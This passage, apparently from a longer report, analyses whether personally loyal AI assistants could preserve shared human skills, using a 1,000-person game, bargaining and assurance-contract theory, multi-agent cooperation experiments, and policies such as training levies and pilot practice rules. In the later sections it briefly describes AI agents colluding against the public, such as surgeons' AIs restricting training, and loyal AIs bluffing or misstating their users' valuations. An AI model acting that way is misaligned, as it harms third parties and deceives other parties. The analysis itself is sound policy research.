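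Relying on older preferences is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) used simulations and mathematical models to study assistants aligned with their users' past preferences in a society with changing norms. It identified value lock-in as one of the main risks and recommended assistants that leave people free to develop their views. If people came to value manual skills only after a long blackout, assistants that relied on their earlier preferences might keep helping them delegate.

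### Good assistants and a good society

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *ARCHES*, argues that giving everyone an AI that made them better at getting what they wanted would not automatically make society healthier, and might make it decline faster. Making each AI more loyal to its user wouldn't help. Critch would prefer AI that fits into society, which requires that other people can see what it is doing and that it is beneficial and fair.

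One reply is that people depend on a healthy society, so a perfectly loyal AI would realise that its user wanted it to behave this way. Critch accepts that this might happen but thinks it is safer to build AI that behaves this way from the start than to hope that a loyal AI will work out what its user wants. The 1,000-person game gives another reason for caution. Its users all want a society in which everyone keeps the skill, and would say so, but that gives a single AI no reason to tell its own user to keep it.

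The game shows that Critch's more cautious claim is right, since the best advice for each user leaves all users worse off than before AI. It doesn't show how common such cases are. Helping individuals can also strengthen a society, for example when an assistant explains the city budget to residents who couldn't follow it before.

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned AIs isn't necessarily an aligned group. The paper cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with AI models that had learned to follow Claude's constitution. When the models worked as an organisation, they achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann also cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues, who counted an AI agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could push a whole population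 of such agents towards the opposite opinion.

Großmann acknowledges that none of the cited studies showed that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Small flaws in each agent may therefore have caused the bad results. Such flaws can't explain the result of the 1,000-person game, which assumes that each AI serves its user perfectly, but the game is hypothetical, unlike the experiments. Alignment can still carry over from individuals to groups. If a skill benefits only the person who has it, good advice to each person adds up to a good result for everyone.

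The problem can also reappear at a higher level. An AI aligned with a whole law firm, rather than one lawyer, would consider how each lawyer's skill helps colleagues. But it would still advise the firm to stop training beginners if most of the benefit went to rival firms. Großmann argues more generally that alignment at one level of organisation does not guarantee alignment at the next.

### What alignment cannot do

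Whether aligned AI could solve the problem depends partly on the definition of alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception called "social judiciousness", under which an AI is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. An assistant that sped up enfeeblement would then be misaligned even if its users liked it, so it would be wrong to say that aligned AI would make enfeeblement worse. But the definition doesn't include a method for building an AI that avoids doing so.

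Großmann objects to judging alignment by results, because almost any failure could then count as misalignment, and the verdict would depend on when people judged. In the worked example of knowledge collapse with an AI precision of 1, the AI would count as aligned for six periods and misaligned from the seventh, even though it had not changed.

Individually aligned AI can preserve a shared skill when the skill is worth the effort to its holder in the long run, or when users take enough pride in it or care enough about strangers. So "cannot solve" is too strong if it means "can never solve", but a narrower form of premise 5 holds. An AI that serves each user separately counts benefits to strangers only as much as its user does, and it can't assume that other people will do their part.

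Such an AI might advise its user to drop the skill now but vote for a law that would make everyone, including her, keep it. She would gain 14 if everyone kept the skill instead of dropping it, and voting takes her very little effort.

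## Whether personal AIs could coordinate for their users

A user who votes for such a law may wait years for it to pass. In the meantime, her AI could contact the AIs of the other 999 people and propose that all 1,000 users keep the skill. Each user would then get 22 instead of 8, so even AIs that served only their own users would seem to have good reason to agree. If such deals worked, individually aligned AI could close the gap. Premise 5 would be false, and the assistants themselves would provide the coordination that premise 6 calls for.

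### Coase's bargain

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many externalities by bargaining, without a regulator. Suppose smoke from a factory does $500 of damage to a neighbour, and a filter costs $300. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it between $300 and $500 to install the filter. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter itself, because compensating her would cost more. The filter is installed either way, and the legal right only affects who pays. But real bargains have transaction costs, such as the effort of finding the people concerned, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, and bargaining works only if these costs are low.

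In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others instantly. A lorry's AI might pay a small fee to drive down a street where a child with asthma lives, or pick another route if the fee is too high. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the UK agency ARIA, describes AI representatives that could cheaply find partners, negotiate and check results on people's behalf.

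The same reasoning seems to apply to the 1,000-person game. Suppose nobody else keeps the skill. A person who kept it would give up 10 and gain 4.02, while the other 999 would gain 0.02 each. If each of them paid her 0.01, she would receive 9.99 and come out 4.01 ahead, and each of them would come out 0.01 ahead. Collecting 999 payments that small is impractical for a person today, but AIs could do it at almost no cost.

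Yet each of the 999 would do even better by not paying. If the other 998 pay, she will keep the skill anyway, and the person who refused will still benefit. Paying her is itself a contribution to a public good, so making bargaining easier doesn't solve the free-rider problem. Krier's examples mostly avoid this problem. The lorry can't use the street without paying. If 10,000 residents jointly sell a factory permission to pollute, a resident presumably has to join them to get a share of the money, whereas people benefit from a shared skill whether or not they help pay for it.

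### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract commits the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high. Some residents stay home because they expect the others to build it. But even a resident who would never knowingly free ride may stay home, because her work will be wasted if too few people turn up. The mayor can remove that worry by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to finish the dike.

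In the 1,000-person game, the signers would promise to keep the skill if their number reached some threshold. Any threshold above 300 makes them better off than if everyone dropped the skill.

| Signatures required | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 8.02 | 14.02 | 12.2 |
| 600 | 14 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 999 | 21.98 | 27.98 | 22.0 |
| 1,000 | 22 | (no outsiders) | 22 |

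If exactly the required number have signed, no signer wants to withdraw, because the contract would collapse and she would get 8. But she would rather have been an outsider, since outsiders get 6 more. Requiring all 1,000 people to sign leaves no outsiders, but then the contract fails if even one person doesn't sign. If each person independently had a 99.9% chance of signing, all 1,000 would sign only 37% of the time.

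Tabarrok's "dominant" version adds a bonus for the signers if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) illustrates it with a public good worth $100 to each person. If enough people sign, each signer pays $80 and gains $20. If too few sign, they keep their money and the organiser pays them a bonus. In the 1,000-person game, an organiser could require everyone's signature and promise each signer 1 unit if anyone refused. Signing would bring 9 units instead of 8 if the contract failed, and 22 instead of 8 if it succeeded. A loyal AI would sign at once, without having to trust any other AI. To cover the risk of paying the bonuses, the organiser could charge a fee out of the 14 units each person gains if the contract succeeds.

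In a laboratory experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods, according to Cato Unbound. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that later experiments with the same two economists also worked.

But the guarantee holds only if the contract needs everyone's signature. Tabarrok proves that when it needs fewer, exactly the required number sign and the rest free ride. The exception is a benefit that the organiser can withhold from people who don't sign, such as a bridge with a gate, because then signing is worthwhile at any threshold. A training course would fit this exception, but a population able to spot mistakes in official figures would not, because it protects people whether or not they sign.

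Tabarrok's result also assumes that the organiser knows what the good is worth to people. In a case he considers, where valuations vary widely and each person knows only their own, the most profitable contract for a large group fails about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce, because the organiser gambles on a high price.

### The advantage of staying out

All-or-nothing contracts have another weakness, which fast bargaining makes worse. Suppose 999 people sign and one refuses, so the contract fails. The 999 could then sign a new contract without her and get 21.98 each instead of 8, while she would get 27.98. If she expects this, her best move is to refuse from the start, and the same is true of everybody else. When a contract took months to draw up, people might have believed a threat to abandon the project if anyone refused. They have less reason to believe it when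 AIs can draw up a replacement in a second.

Dixit and Olson (1997) make a similar point against Coase in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* In their model, people first decide whether to join the bargaining, and only those who join make a deal. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even tiny transaction costs can eliminate the efficient outcome. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, from *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two people who are free to make contracts always reach an efficient result. But when there are more than two people and they are free to stay out of the negotiations, in some situations they never reach one.

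In the 1,000-person game, once 301 people have joined the agreement, they gain by keeping the skill even if nobody else joins. The other 699 can therefore stay out and still benefit. None of the 301 wants to leave, because the remaining 300 would no longer gain by keeping the skill. But each gains only 0.02 by taking part, so the agreement fails if joining is even slightly more trouble than that.

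Easy bargaining would help most here. If AI made joining almost effortless, the 301 might stay together, and the average payoff would rise from 8 to about 12.2, still well short of 22. If 100 specialists could provide the whole shared benefit, bargaining would fall short by a similar margin, producing only 31 of them.

Each user would also like her AI to be the first to announce that she will never sign and that nothing can change this. Up to 699 people could do this and still count on the others to make a deal. If 700 did it at once, the remaining 300 would have no reason to keep the skill, and everyone would get 8.

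The AIs could avoid this by promising in advance not to sign any replacement contract. If someone then refused, nobody would keep the skill, so nobody would gain by refusing. But once someone did refuse, the other users would want to release their AIs from the promise, and a loyal AI would presumably agree. The promise would therefore need an outside enforcer, such as a court.

### Obstacles that AI could remove, and some it could not

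AI could make it almost effortless to find partners and draft an agreement. An assistant with information about its user's skills could look for everyone who benefits from them, including people the user has never heard of. It could also explain the terms to each of them in a few sentences.

Checking that people practise is harder. After everyone has signed, each person can still gain about 6 by secretly letting the skill lapse. Her own AI sees how much she practises, but if it is loyal to her it is a poor witness, because she would want it to say that she had practised. The group would need an examiner that answered to all its members. AI could make examinations cheap enough to hold often, though someone would have to make sure that people weren't using AI to pass them. Occasional checks can be enough if the penalty is large. For example, if an examiner catches one lapse in ten, the penalty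 has to be more than about 60 to outweigh a gain of 6.

People can also hide how much they value the skill. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study projects that require everyone's consent when each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. They prove that, under mild conditions, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

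Suppose, for example, that a reserve of trained engineers would cost $10 a head. Half the population values it at $5 each and half at $20, so it is worth $12.50 on average and they should set it up. People who value it at $5 won't consent to pay more than that. Someone who values it at $20 can claim it is worth only $5 to her, because in a large group her claim will almost never decide whether the project goes ahead. The organisers can therefore collect only about $5 a head, half of what they need. A loyal AI would not help, since it would understate its user's valuation for her, or at least let her do so.

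Krier suggests that members of a group privately enter their lowest acceptable price and let software turn these into a single offer. He argues that members would have no reason to exaggerate, because they would all get the same price and exaggerating might prevent the deal. A common price can keep people honest, but Mailath and Postlewaite's result still applies. In the example, a common charge of $5 raises too little money, and half the population doesn't consent to a common charge of $10.

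AIs might do better by opening their records to one another. Someone who valued the reserve at $5 could let her AI prove this from her records, and the other AIs could then infer that anyone who refused had more to gain from the reserve. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that dominant assurance contracts raise little money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Its author suggests that advanced AI might help by predicting people's valuations better. This could work, but people would have to give up a lot of privacy.

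Holding out means refusing a deal to get better terms. In the 1,000-person game, the last person to sign an all-or-nothing contract decides whether each of the other 999 gains 14, or nearly 14,000 in total. Anyone who managed to sign last could demand a large share of that gain. AIs can haggle faster than people, but a loyal AI may also be a more patient and convincing bluffer. Krier would discourage bluffing by taxing whatever price people name, so someone who demanded an absurd sum would have to pay tax on it. That could work among people who already belong to a club with such a rule, but anyone else could avoid the tax by staying out, unless a government made them pay.

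AI can do least for people who haven't been born, because they can't take part in any bargain. If each cohort in the model of knowledge collapse is a generation, they are most of the people who lose. An AI could estimate what they would be willing to pay for today's adults to keep studying, but they can't pay it. The living could borrow the money, spend it on teachers and leave the debt to their descendants, but only a government can make people repay a loan they never agreed to.

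### Experiments with AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. In one game, three players each choose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a player 1 point and gives all three players 0.5 each. Everyone gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if they all do. The researchers told six AI models to maximise their own points and had them play in every combination. With no way to make agreements, the models averaged 1.017 points, so they hardly cooperated.

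When the same players met repeatedly, the average rose to 1.166. It was 1.237 when they could hand their decision to a mediator, which could contribute for them if the others had also handed over theirs. It was highest when they could sign contracts to pay one another depending on who contributed, at 1.438, or 88% of the possible gain. The AIs designed the contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. In this game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did.

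This experiment is the best evidence so far that loyal AIs could negotiate a way out of a public goods problem, but it left out most of the obstacles. It had only three players, who all knew exactly what everything was worth. The contract took effect only if all three accepted it, and the researchers' software enforced it. Refusing in the hope that the others will go ahead without you is a much better gamble among 1,000 people than in such a small group, where it is a poor one.

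The average also doesn't show which models lost out by cooperating. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.846, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed, while the small model Qwen3-30B averaged 1.776. These figures varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" to players who didn't cooperate. People represented by such an AI might help to preserve a skill for everyone and end up worse off themselves.

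Success can also depend on a single unreliable participant. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six AI players started with 40 units each and chose whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the total came to less than 120, they risked losing everything they had kept. This resembles an assurance contract, except that players who have paid in don't get their money back. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, with nearly every player paying exactly 2 units each round. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round.

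Groups whose members contributed more than their share could still reach the target with such a partner, but this safety margin can leave players with much less. Groups of Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but they contributed so much that each player kept only about 5 units on average, compared with 25.5 under the best possible play.

The agents were also not very good at representing anyone's interests. Four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk, so they were giving money away for nothing. Several identified the choice that would pay more at a given level of risk but didn't make it. When the researchers told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, most stopped contributing at zero risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. An assistant that contributes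 its share whatever the stakes might commit its user to preserving mental arithmetic as readily as the ability to restart a power grid.

Differences in instructions may explain why some studies find AI agents generous and others find them selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could choose to join an institution whose members rewarded or punished one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in a similar experiment. o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were small enough to count as free riding. These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately gave them no goal. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, where the agents were told to maximise their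 own points, recent models almost never cooperated without a mechanism to encourage it, whether or not they reasoned first. An agent's generosity when it has no goal is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as somebody's loyal representative.

Users may also switch to the assistants they see doing best. Within a group, whoever pays least always earns most, as long as the players have a chance of keeping their savings. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when players copy those who earn more. In a population of six, this favoured the model that paid least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups formed by this copying reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, the model that paid exactly its share won at moderate and high risk. So competition between assistants could destroy cooperation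 if people mainly compared themselves with their own small group, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

People who delegate to artificial agents can also cooperate better than people who play for themselves. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments on this kind of collective risk in which groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. This may be because members had to settle on a plan beforehand and couldn't give in to temptation in the last round. That would help people keep an agreement, but it doesn't show that they would sign one if they could get its benefits without signing.

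### Firms, states and their representatives

People may have to bargain with organisations as well as with one another. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seizes power. Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, who helped write the paper that introduced the idea, have both considered whether personal AI representatives would prevent it.

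Kulveit, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks personal AIs would help but wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment. Companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and can spend more on them. Someone who sues a large company today can still outwit it because both sides rely on human brains, but a cheap AI would probably lose to an expensive one. Even if every AI were equally good, a company's AIs could share information and pursue one plan, while individuals' AIs would serve people who wanted different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that is aligned with its citizens.

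Krier is more hopeful about representatives, but the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Krier proposes public vouchers so that poor people can afford a good AI representative, and he wants a state to enforce contracts and limit what AIs may do. Vouchers would guarantee everyone a minimum, but they wouldn't stop a company from buying a much better representative.

Duvenaud is less certain than Kulveit. He considers it an open empirical question whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He gives the example of several communities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But the cleverest might rush to make binding threats, and the less clever might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. The 1,000-person game suggests that coordination could get easier and harder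 at once. Cleverer AIs would help 301 people reach an agreement, but they would also help the other 699 make sure they stayed out of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about AIs that are loyal to individuals. He expects people to ask their AIs whether a new way of running a company or country would leave them powerless, and to reject it if it would. Shareholders, for instance, would vote to keep control. He thinks this requires no coordination, because each person who wants to keep power has enough reason to protect it. He accepts that people pursuing power separately could in principle all end up with almost none, but he sees no plausible way for this to happen.

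Greenblatt may be right about power but not about skill. Someone who loses control of her company bears much of the loss herself, so a loyal AI would warn her against it. When she lets a shared skill lapse, strangers bear nearly all of the loss, so the same AI has much less reason to object. A group of shareholders could keep firm control of a power company while nobody in the country remembered how to restart the grid by hand. Their AIs would have protected their interests at least until the AI running the grid failed.

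An agreement can also benefit the people who sign it while harming everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that methods for helping AIs cooperate could also help them collude. For example, surgeons' AIs might agree that their users will all keep up their skills, but also that they will train fewer newcomers so that fees stay high. Iason Gabriel and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), count an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user in ways that harm society. By that standard, the surgeons' assistants would all be misaligned, even though each had served its own user well.

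Kulveit's point that organisations coordinate better than individuals may mean that some skills are easier to preserve. Suppose ten law firms would together gain $350,000 from each beginner that one of them trained. Their AIs would need to bring together only ten parties, and each firm would have a large enough stake to make bargaining worthwhile. The firms could also check one another's training records more easily than 1,000 strangers could check one another's practice. But a company that sells AI may earn more from customers who can't work without it, so its AIs would have good reason to bargain against any agreement that kept those customers in practice.

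## Rules, payments and reserves that could maintain expertise

In the 1,000-person game, someone who keeps the skill gives up 10 and gets back only 4.02. She would have reason to keep it if she received another 6 for doing so, or lost 6 for dropping it. Voluntary contracts rarely achieve this, because people do better by staying out of them. Governments, employers and professional bodies can influence people who would rather stay out by taxing them, fining them or refusing them a licence. If premise 6 is right, closing the gap requires powers of this kind. But an institution with such powers could also make people support a skill that nobody needs.

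### Required practice

Suppose everyone in the game has to keep the skill or pay a penalty of more than 6. Everyone then keeps it and gets 22, minus the cost of checking. This rule is good if the public needs everybody's skill, but wasteful if 100 specialists would be enough, because the other 900 people practise unnecessarily.

Airlines need every pilot to be competent, since any of them may have to take over from a failing autopilot. Yet pilots get little practice at flying by hand. Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that airliners use automation 90% of the time in flight, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the agency by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. Passengers can't tell how well a pilot flies by hand, so an airline that pays for extra practice is unlikely to attract more passengers.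 A rule requiring all airlines to provide this practice stops any of them from saving money by skimping on it.

Much of what the FAA has issued on manual flying is advice. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, including for whole departures and arrivals. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) expands on this and notes that its own guidance has no legal force. Both advise against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. They say the captain should instead weigh the weather, the traffic and the state of the crew each time. This is sensible, because a quota could tempt a tired pilot to switch off the autopilot in heavy traffic to make up hours, but it leaves inspectors with little to count.

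The FAA had already encouraged manual flying in January 2013, but the audit found that the agency didn't know whether pilots had done any more of it since. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One airline restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

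Binding rules are easier to check. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, a 2013 regulation, made airlines emphasise manual handling more in training, including recovery from stalls. Instructors can watch each pilot do this in a simulator. But the Office of Inspector General cites a NASA study which found that responses pilots had practised in predictable training sessions might not carry over to real flights. The FAA now suggests adding surprises, such as having a pilot fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out.

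To protect unaided skill, examiners also have to test candidates without automated help. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded checks to reduce the risk of a mistake, which the rules allowed. Doctors or accountants who consulted AI during an exam would prove only that they could work with it. A single exam at the start of a career prevents never-skilling, but it doesn't prevent deskilling in the years that follow.

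Professionals who say they stay in practice may still perform below standard, so asking them is no substitute for testing them. In a 2010 study that the auditors describe, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When tested using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged between 2.4 for holding patterns and 3.2 for take-offs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

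Practice on ordinary flights is cheap, but pilots get less and less of it and now fly by hand mainly during take-off and landing. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) describes plans for what may become the first automated take-off system on commercial passenger jets. If pilots came to use such systems on most flights, airlines would have to pay for more simulator time to replace the lost practice.

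### A levy on employers

A government could also pay people to keep a skill. In the 1,000-person game, it could pay 6 to everyone who keeps the skill and tax all 1,000 people 6 each. Everyone would then keep the skill and end up with 22. If 100 specialists could provide the whole shared benefit, the government could pay them 6 each and tax everyone 0.6. Specialists and non-specialists would all end up with 27.4. Nobody could avoid the tax by dropping the skill.

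The same reasoning applies to firms. In the earlier example, because of AI, a law firm would lose $100,000 on each beginner it trained, although the industry would gain $350,000. A payment of slightly more than $100,000 would get the firm to train beginners again. A training levy raises the money from employers, including those that hire experts whom other firms trained.

The UK has had an apprenticeship levy since April 2017. Employers pay 0.5% of the part of their annual pay bill above £3 million, so a firm with a £5 million pay bill pays £10,000. The money for training in England goes into an account for each firm. The government adds 10%, and the firm has 24 months to spend the money on apprenticeships. Since the firm has already paid the levy, using the account costs it nothing more. According to the Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025), the levy raised £3.9 billion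 in one recent year.

The levy seems to have had some effect on the firms that pay it. Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes*, compared training in 2015/16 with training in 2018/19. Apprenticeship starts fell from about 500,000 to about 390,000 a year, but firms that paid the levy did better than similar firms that didn't. Among those just above the £3 million threshold, the advantage was 0.1 to 0.5 starts per 100 employees, which is large relative to their starting rates of about 1 per 100 at the lower levels of apprenticeship and 0.1 at the higher level. There was no sign that firms had cut other training to make room.

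This comparison may overstate the levy's benefits. Firms that paid it used less than half of the money in the first two years, while smaller firms, whose apprenticeships the government mostly funds, may have had to take on fewer apprentices than they wanted because public money ran short. If so, part of the levy-paying firms' advantage comes from the smaller firms doing worse. The government also introduced other reforms around the same time, such as a minimum apprenticeship length of 12 months. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, concluded that the levy had failed because employers weren't investing more in training overall and the number of apprenticeships had fallen, especially for young people.

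Firms have also spent levy money on the people who needed it least. The share of new apprenticeships at the lowest level fell from as much as 60% to 37%, while the share at the higher level rose from 4% to 19%. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) reports that £430 million went on apprenticeships for people who already had a degree-level qualification in 2023–24, and that employers relabelled existing training as apprenticeships. Firms have good reason to relabel management courses this way, because they lose the money if they don't spend it on apprenticeships. If AI mainly displaces beginners, a levy that pays for managers' courses does little to replace those beginners.

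The government is trying to correct this with a new Growth and Skills Levy, which will shift money towards younger learners and leave employers to pay for more master's-level training themselves, according to Skills England's *evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026). But the IFS, a London research institute, warns that if the levy also lets employers spend the money on other kinds of training, much of it may go on training they would have provided anyway. Suppose a subsidy is $110,000 per beginner, and firms would have trained four out of five of these beginners without it. Each additional beginner then costs $550,000. If the industry funds the subsidy itself, most of that money goes back to the firms that paid it, whereas taxpayers would not get their money back if they funded it.

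The best subsidy for each kind of training would depend on how underprovided it is. IFS's *Investment in training and skills* (2023) accepts this in principle but considers the shortfall too hard to measure, and recommends one rate for all employers. AI makes a single rate less suitable. In the law-firm example, the firm gained $100,000 from each beginner before AI took over the routine work, so it needed no subsidy then. The British levy also covers training courses but not wages. The whole cost of a beginner in the example is her pay and her senior colleagues' time, so such a levy would hardly help the firm unless it covered supervision.

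### People who keep a skill in reserve

The US Navy brought back celestial navigation, the skill of working out a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars, after almost giving it up. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The academy started again in 2015, on orders from the head of the Navy, in case a cyberattack, an electrical fault or a satellite failure left a ship without GPS. The Navy also made the skill a core competency for officers so that it would remain a requirement.

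The Navy had an easier problem than the 1,000 people in the game because it pays for the training, its own ships benefit, and it can order officers to attend. It also resumed training at the academy after a gap of only nine years, with a textbook available and a sailing team that used the stars in an ocean race. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that yachtsmen still bought sextants, the instruments for measuring the height of stars, as a backup. These hobbyists are an unpaid reserve of the skill, but few people practice restarting power grids as a hobby.

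When the U.S. Navy brought back navigation by the stars for officers, it had to begin almost from scratch with its students. In LAist's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, an instructor asks a class of 20 whether they have ever found their position using the stars, and one student raises a hand halfheartedly while another wavers.

Requiring a skill doesn't guarantee that people will be good at it. The Naval Academy's celestial navigation course includes only three hours of classroom teaching, though nearly 600 students a year also get some exposure to the subject on summer cruises. The Coast Guard requires its largest ships to stay proficient, but the U.S. Naval Institute says most of their sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from officers on watch. Counting sextants is easier than testing whether officers can use them, and a regulator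 paying for a reserve of grid engineers could similarly end up counting certificates instead of testing skill. It would do better to hold unannounced drills and base payment on the results.

Human experts kept in reserve can be useful even if they perform worse than the machines they back up. A skilled navigator using the stars may only be able to estimate a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, which is good enough in mid-ocean but not near rocks. Engineers who restart a grid by hand need to get power to hospitals, but they don't need to run the grid as efficiently as AI would.

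Some people could make a living from keeping and teaching a skill. Japan, for example, gives "living national treasures", who are master craftspeople and performers, annual grants to maintain their art and train successors. For grid engineers, the money could come from electricity bills. In the earlier example, a reserve of 1,000 people cost each of 10 million customers $2 a year and saved them $6 on average. The reserve's members would also have to train their replacements.

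Such a reserve is vulnerable to cuts in quiet years, when it looks like a waste of money. It is also likely to outlast the need for it, because its members know most about whether anyone still needs the skill but would lose their jobs by admitting that nobody does. Someone outside the reserve should therefore review the risk of failure and the cost of alternatives such as spare equipment.

### Better sharing

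Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in the model of knowledge collapse, pooling more of what people learn always raises long-run welfare. Pooling spreads more of each person's discoveries to others, and the larger stock of general knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn.

Pooling findings among more people can help a lot, as long as they still learn a fair amount for themselves. In the worked example with an AI precision of 1, doubling the number of people who pool their findings raises the long-run stock from 0.8 to about 2.0 and more than triples each person's effort. The long-run payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.71, slightly more than people got before AI. But at a precision of 3, the pool would have to be more than 750 times as large to prevent a complete collapse.

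The Stone Center gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this remedy because it doesn't require a company to make its product worse, and a country or profession can start without waiting for anyone else. They suggest rewarding contributors with reputation, or giving free AI access to people who supply data or corrections.

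Rewards for contributions will also attract bad ones. Someone who wants free access could have AI write a hundred plausible bug reports in a few minutes. Volunteers or paid editors would have to sort through them, and finding these people is usually harder than paying for a website. Sharing also preserves only what people can write down. A crew with a complete manual for restarting a substation still needs practice.

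### Suspending AI, then capping its accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider having a regulator limit AI directly, by adding random errors to its recommendations to make them less accurate. If the stock of general knowledge is already low, the regulator first suspends the recommendations so that people have to learn for themselves. Once the stock has recovered, the regulator restores them with a permanent cap on their accuracy. If the stock is still high, the suspension is unnecessary.

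The suspension does surprisingly little harm in the worked example. After 40 cohorts have used AI with a precision of 3, the stock has fallen to about 0.23. Suspending AI then lowers the next cohort's payoff from 0.35 to 0.25. The second cohort does about as well as it would have with AI, and the third does much better, with a payoff of 0.49. But this result relies on the model's optimistic assumption that people can start learning again without teachers.

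The cap is harder to defend because its benefits come late. Suppose a society with a full stock of knowledge gets AI with a precision of 3 and caps the precision at 0.45, the best level in the long run. The cap lowers the first cohort's payoff from 0.91 to 0.75. It leaves the first five cohorts worse off and all later cohorts better off. If a cohort is a generation, nobody alive when the cap begins would benefit.

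Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no policy that eventually settles on a constant cap has a higher long-run average payoff than theirs. But an average over an infinite future gives no weight to any finite number of early cohorts, so it doesn't count the harm to a patient in those cohorts who is misdiagnosed because a regulator added errors to the diagnosis. The proof therefore doesn't refute the objection that the policy wastes good advice. A cap could waste even more if it also slowed AI's own discoveries.

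Kallel and El Louadi think the cap is politically infeasible. No company has a reason to make its product worse, and one that does so alone will lose customers. "Accuracy" can mean many things, so it would be hard to define in a treaty, and governments would struggle to check compliance abroad. Countries with the best AI have the most to lose by agreeing. People could also download a model and run it without the cap. Kallel and El Louadi do see room for rules within particular sectors and for warnings like those on medicines.

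Hospitals could get much of the benefit of unaided practice without giving any patient worse advice. A trainee could make a diagnosis unaided while a senior doctor sees the AI's recommendation and corrects the trainee if necessary. This takes the senior doctor's time, but the trainee's errors don't reach the patient.

### Tools that guide before they answer

An AI company could set its assistant to ask for the user's attempt or give a hint before answering. With Turkish school students, a tutor of this kind avoided the loss of skill that an ordinary chatbot caused. This approach takes more of the user's time and loses the company customers. Nobody outside the company has to check anything.

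A company acting alone can offer practice to people who want to learn for their own benefit. But if it required practice in the 1,000-person game, its customers would switch to a rival, even if they all agreed that everyone ought to practise. The requirement would also annoy experts who need help quickly, such as an engineer dealing with a blackout.

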